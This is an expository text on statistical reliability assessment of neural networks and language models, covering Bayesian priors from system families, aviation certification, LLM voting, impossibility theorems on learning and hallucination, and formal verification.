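| Share of bad members in the family | After 1,000 tests without failure | After 10,000 | After 50,000 |
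|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.0007% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 23% | 11% | 0.2% |

A failure would be far more informative than a success. If the new member failed on its first demand, the chance that it was bad would rise from 5 to 98 per cent. The 300-image test in the previous section could separate good networks from bad because the bad ones failed on 1 image in 10. Here the bad members fail a thousand times less often, so a short test can hardly detect them.

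The assessor needs an accurate estimate of the share of bad members, but the size of the family limits how accurate the estimate can be. If 1 of 20 earlier members was bad, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, the range of the table. The supplier who has trained six obstacle classifiers without a complaint knows even less. Even if all six were known to be good, the supplier could say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 39 per cent of such classifiers are bad. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 earlier members, all of them good. It doesn't help that the six networks have labelled billions of images correctly, because the sample is still only six networks.

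An assessor must also decide how reliable a new system is likely to be relative to similar ones. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tentative analysis of US aviation records that put the failure rates of some avionics software between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. All of these systems had failed badly enough to prompt official safety directives. A new system's failure rate might fall anywhere in that hundredfold range or outside it. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that measuring high reliability after years of use is different from assuring it before deployment.

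### Confidence that software has no faults at all

The good members in the example still fail occasionally, but if software is simple enough, an assessor may think a program probably has no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the certification of aircraft software rests on this belief. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software at the most critical of the four levels they list and 26 at the least critical. On their account, meeting more objectives gives certifiers more confidence that the software has no faults, rather than supporting a claim that it has fewer.

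Let P₀ be the probability that the software has no faults, and q its failure probability per demand if it does have some. The chance of surviving n independent demands is then

P(survive n) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term covers software without faults, which survives every flight. The second covers faulty software that survives by luck, and it shrinks as n grows. A certifier who is 99 per cent sure that the software has no faults can therefore claim at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving any number of flights. Without this belief, a certifier could claim a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 million flights only if the failure probability were no more than 1 in 10 billion per flight, which no feasible test could demonstrate.

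Certifiers also want some protection in case the software is faulty, and Rushby and colleagues use test flights to provide it. They don't know q, the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, so they use the value that makes the prediction worst. Suppose the certifier is only 90 per cent sure that the software has no faults, and the software has completed 1,000 test flights without a failure. For a prediction about the next 1,000 flights, the worst value of q is about 1 in 1,400, because software that failed much more often would probably have failed in the test, and software that failed much less often would probably survive the next 1,000 flights as well. The chance of surviving those flights is still 97.4 per cent. For the next 10,000 flights, the chance in the worst case is 92.7 per cent. For somebody with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only 50 and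 9 per cent.

An airliner type may make hundreds of millions of flights, but only perhaps a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that certifiers build confidence in stages. The evidence at certification needs to cover only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they count as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. The first passengers carry more of the risk than later ones, and an authority would have to be willing to accept that.

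The value of P₀ has to come from the family, since nobody can directly observe that a program has no faults. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met certain objectives would ever fail because of a flaw of the relevant kind, or counting systems in service that never have. They present both as experiments still to do, and admit that both have weaknesses. One is the number of systems needed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of a family has no faults would take about 300 members, none of them faulty. Also, a system that has never failed may still have a fault that nobody has triggered.

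A neural network probably cannot be free of faults in this sense. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's failure probability into three parts: how far the trained network falls short of the best one its architecture allows, how far that one falls short of the best possible classifier, and the errors that even the best possible classifier would make. Errors of the last kind occur when an image is ambiguous, such as a blur that two people would label differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers aim to reduce the first two parts to zero, as the equivalent of fault-free software.

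Even if developers achieved this, the guarantee would be weaker. If 1 image in 100,000 is hopelessly ambiguous, even the best possible obstacle classifier has only a 37 per cent chance of classifying 100,000 images without a failure. The first term of the formula would then also shrink as n grows, and the argument would lose its main attraction. Developers would also find it hard to justify much confidence that training had found the best possible classifier, because ordinary networks trained from different seeds disagree on many images.

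### Working from the worst prior

An assessor can seldom defend a complete prior. The supplier's record might justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10 million, but not a particular distribution for the other 5 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only partial beliefs like this one. Zhao and colleagues also list an upper limit on the average failure probability, a probability that the system is perfect, and a minimum chance of passing a given number of tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions the record of similar systems as one kind of evidence that can support such beliefs.

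The method updates every prior that agrees with the stated beliefs and reports the least favourable answer. In simple cases one can find the worst prior by reasoning. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim after n tests without a failure that it is at most b, where b is larger than ε. (Here θ is a single number, unrelated to the difficulty function.) The worst prior makes the systems that satisfy the claim as likely as possible to fail the test, so it puts all of θ at ε. It makes the systems that violate the claim as likely as possible to pass, so it puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. The assessor's confidence in the claim after the tests is then at least

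θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is the family in the earlier example when θ is 95 per cent, ε is 1 in 10 million and b is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who can defend only the 95 per cent belief cannot rule this family out, even if no real family consists of exactly two kinds of system. That assessor therefore cannot claim more than about 95.5 per cent confidence after 1,000 tests.

When the requirement is modest, a good family record saves a lot of testing. To reach 99 per cent confidence that the obstacle classifier meets its limit of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 50 per cent sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10 million needs about 4,600 images without a failure. One who starts out 95 per cent sure needs about 1,650. If the limit were 1 in 10 million, the worst prior would put the remaining 5 per cent of the second assessor's probability just above that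 limit, and neither number of images would noticeably change the assessor's confidence.

The worst prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is pessimistic about one prediction may not be pessimistic about another, so an assessor can't use one cautious prior for everything. The assessor's beliefs are the constraints that the worst prior satisfies, not the prior itself, which puts all the probability on a few isolated values.

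These calculations still assume that tests are independent, and Salako and Zhao drop that assumption too. In their model, λ is the chance that one failure directly follows another. When failures are rare, n tests without a failure count as roughly (1 − λ)n independent ones. If λ is 0.9, the 1,000 tests in the example count as about 100 and lower the chance of a bad member from 5 per cent to only 4.95 per cent. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

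### Whether trained networks form a useful family

Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning requires the new system to be a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Networks that differ only in their random seed nearly meet this requirement, but a family of commercial products does not, because developers change the architecture, the data and the camera from one product to the next, usually hoping to make the new one different from its predecessors. Experiments are then needed to determine whether the old record still applies.

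Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar data with their accuracy on data from changed conditions. On variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite images and wildlife photographs, the two were strongly correlated across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. Developers who know this relationship from earlier networks can therefore test a new one only under the old conditions and predict roughly how accurate it will be under the changed ones. The record of earlier networks is useful for this even if some networks are more accurate than others.

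Not every change of conditions produces such a line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for images of tissue from different hospitals and for some kinds of artificial damage. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where networks that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. A developer needs results from earlier networks under the same changed conditions to know which case applies. A line fitted to overall accuracy also leaves out differences between networks of nearly equal accuracy, such as those D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. These differences may matter more than the line when the requirement is at most 1 failure in 1,000.

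Language models have much in common even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when provider and architecture differed.

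When similar models make the same errors, voting among them is less useful, but their record is a better guide to where a new model will fail. If the new model tends to fail on questions that earlier models got wrong, testers can use importance sampling to choose those questions more often and find more failures with the same number of tests.

### Sharing evidence between related tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* shows how an assessor can let related records inform each other without treating them as identical. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to the different tasks of one language model. They assume that a model's success rates on related tasks cluster around a common average μ, with a number ν describing how tightly. If the model gets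 C out of N test questions right on one task, the estimate for that task, given μ and ν, is

(C + μν) / (N + ν).

The related tasks count as ν extra questions, of which the model got a share μ right. With μ = 0.9 and ν = 50, if the model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly on a new task, the estimate is 87 per cent, close to the average for the related tasks. If it answers 700 of 1,000 correctly, the estimate is 71 per cent, and the related tasks have little effect. The method estimates μ and ν from the data. Because the assessor can't justify a single prior for them, the method uses a range of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates.

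Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. Three of the models scored between 88 and 90 per cent on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and between 82 and 86 per cent on RACE-H, a school reading test. The fourth, GPT-4o, scored 91 per cent on BoolQ but only 55 per cent on RACE-H. An assessor would not have expected this from GPT-4o's score on BoolQ or from the other models' scores on RACE-H. This result is uncertain, however, because the paper's discussion ranks GPT-4o above two of the other models on RACE-H, which contradicts its table of scores.

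If the 55 per cent is right, GPT-4o's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions. It would answer about 87 per cent correctly with nine BoolQ questions for every RACE-H question, and about 59 per cent with the proportions reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would answer about 89 and 85 per cent correctly on the same two mixes.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6 per cent and between 100 and 1,000 questions per task. Sharing evidence between tasks made little difference. When they based the mix of tasks on the sizes of the data sets, which didn't match the true mix, their method's central estimates ranged from 57.1 to 57.5 per cent, while a simple method that treated each task separately gave 57.3. Related records should help most when the new record is very short. The method treats each language model separately,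 so it doesn't yet use the history of earlier models to judge a new one, although the same mathematics would allow it.

### Three models reading the same page

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used this method in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, which returns to Eckhardt and Lee's question of whether several versions are better than one. Three language models read saved web pages about chemical substances and listed the official hazard codes on each page. The system kept every code that a majority of the models reported. Each model processed nine pages ten times, and an answer counted as correct only if the list matched the official record exactly.

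The table gives failures and the range of estimated failure probabilities, assuming that 80 per cent of demands involve substances with several hazard codes. These ranges reflect the choice of prior but not sampling error.

| System | Failures, one code | Failures, several codes | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
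| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

No model failed on the substances with one code, yet the upper end of the estimated failure rate was 7.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 11.5 for Gemini and 13.7 for Qwen. Qwen's figure was higher because the method also took into account its poor results on the harder pages. That seems reasonable, since the test included only two substances with one code.

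Voting protected the system from the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a group of models with its best member rather than its average member. The only wrong vote came after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree on every code, and one had left a code out. The voting program can also fail, and if it failed on 5 per cent of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

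The study provides little evidence on whether the models fail together. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, we would expect both to fail on about three of the runs with several codes, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven such substances, there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the failures were spread across substances at random. Reading the same page ten times shows little more about other pages than reading it once. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of GPT-5-mini's range rose from 3.6 to 33.5 per cent, and the ranges for the vote and for the best model overlapped.

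Their model of shared causes is also narrow, because it only covers cases where all three language models fail at once. GPT-5-mini almost never failed, so it allows for hardly any dependence. But Gemini and Qwen can outvote GPT-5-mini by making the same mistake. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4 per cent of demands, at the rates observed on substances with several codes. If Qwen failed on every page where Gemini failed, both would fail on 10 per cent, and the vote would do no better than Gemini alone whenever the two made the same mistake.

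## Theorems that every member of a class must fail somewhere

A family's record can suggest where a new system is likely to fail, but some theorems prove that every network in a class, or every way of training one, must fail on some demand or task. Passing tests cannot refute such a proof, because the failing demand may be one that nobody tried. The obstacle classifier could label 2,995 random images correctly and still belong to a class whose members all fail somewhere. An assessor therefore needs to know exactly which class the theorem covers, how a developer can build a system outside that class, and whether the failures would ever matter in use.

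### Learning without assumptions about the task

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every method of learning from examples. In the version that David Wolpert published in 1996, every method has an average accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen examples, if the average is taken over all possible ways of giving each input one of two labels.

The proof pairs up tasks. For any image outside the training set, each task in which the image is labeled as showing an obstacle has a partner that differs only in that the image is labeled clear. The training labels are the same in both tasks, so the method produces the same network, which is right about the image in exactly one of them. This holds for every unseen image, so the method's average accuracy on unseen images across all tasks is one half.

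If all these tasks were equally likely, 50,000 labelled images would provide no evidence about the label of the next image. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the problem with the theorem. Real labels follow patterns, which *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures by compression. A plain list of 50,000 two-way labels takes 50,000 bits. If the labels were random, the chance that any program could reproduce them in 100 fewer bits would be at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of photographs and several tables of data, and saved enough bits to rule out random labels with near certainty.

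Even when researchers fed data on subjects such as airline delays into networks designed for photographs, they obtained informative upper limits on the error rate. Simple patterns thus seem to be common across very different real tasks, and neural networks tend to learn such patterns.

In another version of the theorem, which doesn't average over tasks, every learning method has some task on which it does badly with high probability, although another method does perfectly. Compression doesn't answer this version, but the hard task may be one that no road or camera would ever produce. The assessor of the obstacle classifier already knows its task, and a theorem about other tasks doesn't provide a failing image or a failure rate. The theorem also applies equally to any rival method, so it is no argument against deep learning in particular. It does rule out any guarantee of reliability based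 only on the training procedure, with no assumptions about the task.

### Tasks that gradient training cannot learn

Some tasks are easy for other methods but defeat certain ways of training a network. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, studied parity functions. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, all either +1 or −1. The label depends on a hidden subset S of the positions:

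label = the product of xᵢ over all i in S.

The label is +1 if an even number of the chosen positions contain −1, and changing the value at any chosen position reverses the label. Somebody who knows that the label is a parity can find S, the set of chosen positions, by solving a system of linear equations, using only a few more examples than there are positions in total.

Gradient training relies on small improvements, but two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so getting close to one doesn't help in finding another. Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the same collection. For parities of n bits it is 2⁻ⁿ, because two random parities are uncorrelated unless they are identical.

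One experiment illustrates the problem with pictures of 13 by 13 grids. Each square was black with probability one half, and each picture was labelled by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned the labels of its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. About 180 pictures would almost certainly have been enough to find the labelling rule by solving linear equations.

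The theorem covers networks whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n, trained by gradient descent on the whole distribution of inputs with a little random noise added to each update. If n is large enough and training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps (about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000), the network's accuracy on a random parity cannot reach 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). The theorem also requires the learning rate and the size of the gradients to stay within similarly generous limits.

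The theorem thus applies to a class of training procedures, and developers can leave the class by changing the procedure. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that networks can learn anything an efficient method can learn, including parities, if training uses one example at a time and starts from specially constructed weights. The proof has little practical use because these weights make the network imitate another learning program, but it shows that no theorem of this kind can hold for deep learning in general.

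Later research found much simpler ways to avoid the failure. The 2018 theorem is about a parity chosen at random, so it leaves open whether one particular parity, such as that of all the inputs, is hard to learn. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of all inputs perfectly, in a manageable number of steps, if each starting weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random. When they changed only the starting weights, drawing them from a normal distribution instead, learning took exponentially long. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, then proved that every parity above a minimum size is hard for networks with one hidden layer if the starting weights come from a normal distribution and training adds noise.

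Developers can also supply labels for intermediate steps. To learn the parity of eight numbers, a network can first learn the products of pairs, then of fours, then of all eight. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a simple transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a parity this way in a single update if it receives the correct intermediate results during training. Before rejecting a network because of the parity theorem, an assessor would therefore have to check its starting weights and training labels, since either could place it outside the class the theorem covers.

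Abbe and Sandon doubt that the problem affects ordinary image tasks. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it shows an outdoor scene, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights can start learning from a correlation like this. They expect trouble with tasks that depend on the whole input at once, such as deciding whether all the points in a large diagram are connected.

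Failures of this kind are also easy to find. A network that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten of ten random inputs correctly, so even a small acceptance test would reveal the problem. The theorem is more useful to developers, who can use it to avoid a hopeless training procedure, than to an assessor who can test the finished network.

### Accurate networks that are unstable

A network can also do well on ordinary tests but fail when an input is changed very slightly. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that, for certain tasks, every accurate network of a fixed size has this weakness. The theorem covers a hypothesis class, so it applies to every setting of the weights, however the network was trained. Training on deliberately altered images, a common remedy, therefore cannot remove the weakness from these networks.

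The inputs are lists of at least two numbers between 0 and 1, and the theorem applies to an infinite collection of tasks, each with its own family of input distributions. The developers choose an architecture with N₁, N₂, and so on up to N_{L−1} units in its hidden layers. They then draw r training examples and s validation examples, with

r + s ≥ C · max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)···(N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2)},

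where C is a constant. With probability greater than 1 − p, the architecture then includes a network that labels all these examples correctly. But for every network with that architecture, one and the same tiny change, to at most two of the input numbers, produces a wrong output on at least q of the examples. A network of a different size exists that is right on all the examples and stays right under tiny changes.

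Bastounis and colleagues attribute the instability to features that match the labels well but are easy to disturb. For example, a defective camera might leave a faint speck in one corner of the image whenever an obstacle is near. A network that relied on the speck would pass every test with that camera, but a slight change to one pixel could reverse the label it gives.

Developers can avoid the theorem by making the network larger as the amount of data grows. The condition on r + s determines how much data a network of a given size needs before the theorem applies. For the network in the parity experiment, which has three hidden layers of 128 units, this is at least 3.1 billion examples multiplied by C, even for q = 1. The statement of the theorem doesn't give a value for C, but if C is anywhere near 1, 50,000 images are far too few for the theorem to apply. Bastounis and colleagues conclude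 that adding training data can make the problem worse, since with enough data the theorem applies to a fixed architecture.

The changes may also be too small to matter. The theorem guarantees a stable alternative only for changes of at most (C · m/p)⁻⁴, where m is the larger of r and s. With C = 1, p = 5 per cent and 3.1 billion training examples, this limit is less than 10⁻⁴³ of the range from black to white. A camera with 256 brightness levels cannot record a change smaller than about 1/255 of that range. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a stable classifier of fixed size for real road images and changes that a camera could record.

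Bastounis and colleagues also cite many experiments in which changes too small for people to notice altered the output of real networks. These experiments are better evidence about the obstacle classifier than the theorem is. How much their findings matter depends on whether such changes occur in use. Rain and dirt rarely produce exactly the pattern that reverses a label, but an attacker may be able to produce it.

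The same paper also proves that, for some standard training problems, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm can compute it with a probability better than one half, even if the algorithm makes random choices. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can minimise the loss perfectly for a certain shallow network. That result concerns the weights, and it doesn't imply that the function the network computes can't be approximated.

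The answer can also depend on the kind of data. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied networks that reconstruct images from measurements, as in medical scanning. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), they found that an algorithm can compute a suitable network only under some conditions. One is "sparsity in levels", which means roughly that a few components at each scale of detail are enough to describe the image. Under this condition, developers can obtain an accurate and stable network, such as the researchers' own FIRENET.

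For the obstacle classifier, such results mean that no one can guarantee training will always find the best network. But the developers only need a network that meets the requirement, and they can test for that.

### Facts that a language model saw only once

Theorems about language models can give a minimum error rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. They asked how often a model would hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, about such facts even if its training text contained no errors.

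Suppose the training text contains N statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from the same source, and person i comes up with probability pᵢ. The chance that the next statement from this source is about somebody new is, on average,

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

The expected share of the N statements that are about people mentioned exactly once is

(1/N) · Σᵢ N · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

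These sums are almost equal when N is large. If 20 per cent of the statements are about people mentioned once, then about 20 per cent of further statements from the source would be about people who do not appear in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate its source and becomes what is called a base model. If the base model imitates the source well, about 20 per cent of its birthday statements will also be about new people. It has no information about their birthdays, so each date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Its error rate will be about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9 per cent.

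Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 7.7 per cent with a million training examples and 18.0 per cent with 100 million. With only 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which is as uninformative as a vacuous upper bound.

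The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above a certain probability and the total probability of those same answers in the source. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would make no errors. But it would give these birthdays all its probability, while the source gives them about 80 per cent, so δ would be about 20 per cent and the minimum error rate would disappear.

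Pretraining makes this escape unlikely. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of all the likely answers up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, scaling them in one direction would reduce the loss, and an optimiser that can make that change will tend to do so. A well-trained base model therefore has a small δ and must make errors.

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, and this training doesn't have to keep it calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, so the theorem doesn't make errors inevitable for finished products. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their result that way.

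Finished models still guess, however. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.99 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

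An assessor can't ignore abstentions, though. If the vehicle braked whenever the obstacle classifier answered "don't know", a classifier that gave this answer for every image would never mislabel one, but the vehicle would never move.

The theorem also covers fewer errors than the paper's title might suggest. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, or about facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Publications usually appear in several places in that text, so invented references must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

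*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth. A fact is any statement that the source of the documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. This makes little difference for birthdays, where a new statement is almost always false, but it matters for a model that draws correct conclusions from what it has read. The 2025 version lets researchers decide which answers count as errors.

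This theorem gives an assessor more information than the earlier ones. An assessor with access to the training text could estimate a base model's minimum error rate before it is trained, and would know to look for errors about rarely mentioned people. But the rate applies only when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. If users mostly ask about celebrities, the model may be wrong far less often.

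### Certain failure and negligible failure probability

One counterexample refutes a universal claim of safety, such as the claim that no network in a class ever misses a pedestrian. No number of successful tests can refute the opposite claim, that every network in the class fails somewhere. A proof of failure is therefore much harder to challenge than a claim of safety, but it may matter much less in practice.

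Proving that a system must fail on some inputs doesn't show that those inputs are common enough in use to matter. Suppose the images on which the obstacle classifier must fail make up only 1 in 10¹² of those it receives. If it labels 10,000 images a day, it will receive one of them about once in 270,000 years. A counterexample found in testing likewise refutes the claim that the classifier never fails, but not the claim that it fails on at most 1 image in 1,000.

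Rushby and colleagues' argument for certifying aircraft software relies on the certifier's confidence that the software has no faults. A proof that every member of a class fails somewhere undermines this argument by reducing that confidence to zero. The certifier would then need evidence that the probability of failure is tiny, which the theorem doesn't supply.

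## Proofs about one network, and what aviation regulators ask for

A trained network with frozen weights is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so engineers can prove statements about it as they can about any other formula. This approach, called formal verification, covers many inputs to one network rather than many networks.

### Proving the label for a whole box of inputs

The simplest technique replaces each input number with a range and works out the range of every number that follows. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit, which outputs

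h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

The network's score is h − 0.4, and it gives the positive label whenever the score is above zero. Suppose the input lies in the box where x₁ is from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ is from 0.1 to 0.3. Then 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its largest value is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so h also runs from 0.5 to 1.1, and the score runs from 0.1 to 0.7. The network therefore gives the positive label to all of the infinitely many points in the box, and we know this without testing any of them.

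The same technique can fail to prove something true. Add a second hidden unit, g = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and change the score to h − g − 0.1. Over the same box, g runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the calculation puts the score between 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 and 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which leaves the label undecided. But h − g equals x₁ everywhere in the box, so the score never falls below 0.3. The calculated lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest h with the highest g, which no single input produces.

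The proof succeeds if the engineer halves both ranges and repeats the calculation on each of the four smaller boxes. The lowest possible score is then 0.1 in two of them and 0.2 in the other two. This takes little computation with two inputs, but the obstacle classifier's images have 4,096 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ boxes, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

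Practical tools are more sophisticated. *MLEAP*, a study that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis completed in 2024 for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the main types. Solvers write every calculation in the network as a constraint, then use these to prove the property. For some architectures, they can in principle settle every case. Abstract interpretation passes boxes, or more complex shapes that fit more closely, through the network layer by layer. It can handle larger networks but, like the calculation above, may fail to prove a true statement.

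### What such a proof needs

Proofs about image classifiers usually cover a small region around one picture. Suppose an engineer proves that the obstacle classifier keeps its label for a certain photograph when every pixel changes by up to one brightness level. If no pixel is completely black or white, the region contains 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. A photograph of a different cyclist on a different road lies outside the region, and proofs around 10,000 photographs would still not establish how the classifier will label the next new scene. The contractors for EASA likewise found that most of the robustness and stability properties that engineers can verify are local, except for some networks with few inputs.

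A proof also needs a written statement to prove. Nobody can write down which arrays of 4,096 brightness values show an obstacle, so engineers often prove only that the label stays the same within the region. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust in this sense but useless. The proof supports a claim about reliability only if somebody has checked that the label is correct.

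The third difficulty is the size of the network. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, proved ten properties of early aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Christensen and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size, and that no tool in a later comparison for the same application was both complete and able to handle large networks. The networks that Le and Cao verified in 2026 were still small.

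### Adding up small cells

A proof about one region gives no failure probability, because it doesn't take into account how often inputs from that region occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of information. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the network fails within each, and add up the results:

failure probability = Σᵢ wᵢ · λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. This is the earlier calculation for day and night driving, with thousands of conditions instead of two.

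The method needs every cell to have a single correct label. Other researchers had observed that, in several standard image collections, pictures with different labels are at least a certain distance apart, several times larger than the changes robustness researchers usually study. Zhao and colleagues estimate this distance from the data and choose cells small enough to fit within it. They estimate each wᵢ by smoothing the distribution of recorded inputs, then test random points in each cell and count the failures.

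If the labelled examples in a cell agree, the method treats their label as correct for the whole cell. If they disagree, it cautiously assumes that the network always fails there. If a cell has no labelled examples, the method treats the label the network gives most often as correct.

The experiments used three datasets of points on a square, one of them from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and two image datasets.

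| Data | Failure rate on test set | Cells examined | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 62,500 | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 62,500 | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 250,000 | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 170,000 | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23,000 | 23.4% |

For all three sets of points, the estimate is lower than the failure rate on the test set. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of networks trained on such simple data. The rule for cells without labelled examples may be at least as important. If the network mislabels the whole of such a cell, the method takes the network's own majority vote as the correct label and records no failures. Sparse data leaves more cells without examples, and the estimate is almost ten times lower than the test result for the sparse points, but only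 a third lower for the dense points.

An assessor most needs to find the regions where the network does very badly, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if such regions exist.

The confidence limits also look too narrow. For the Siemens points, the upper limit at 97.5 per cent confidence is 0.4899 per cent, against an estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The calculation treats errors in different cells as independent, which Zhao and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The published figures seem to contain an error too. They give the variance as 0.000004, but the limit follows from that number only if it is a standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

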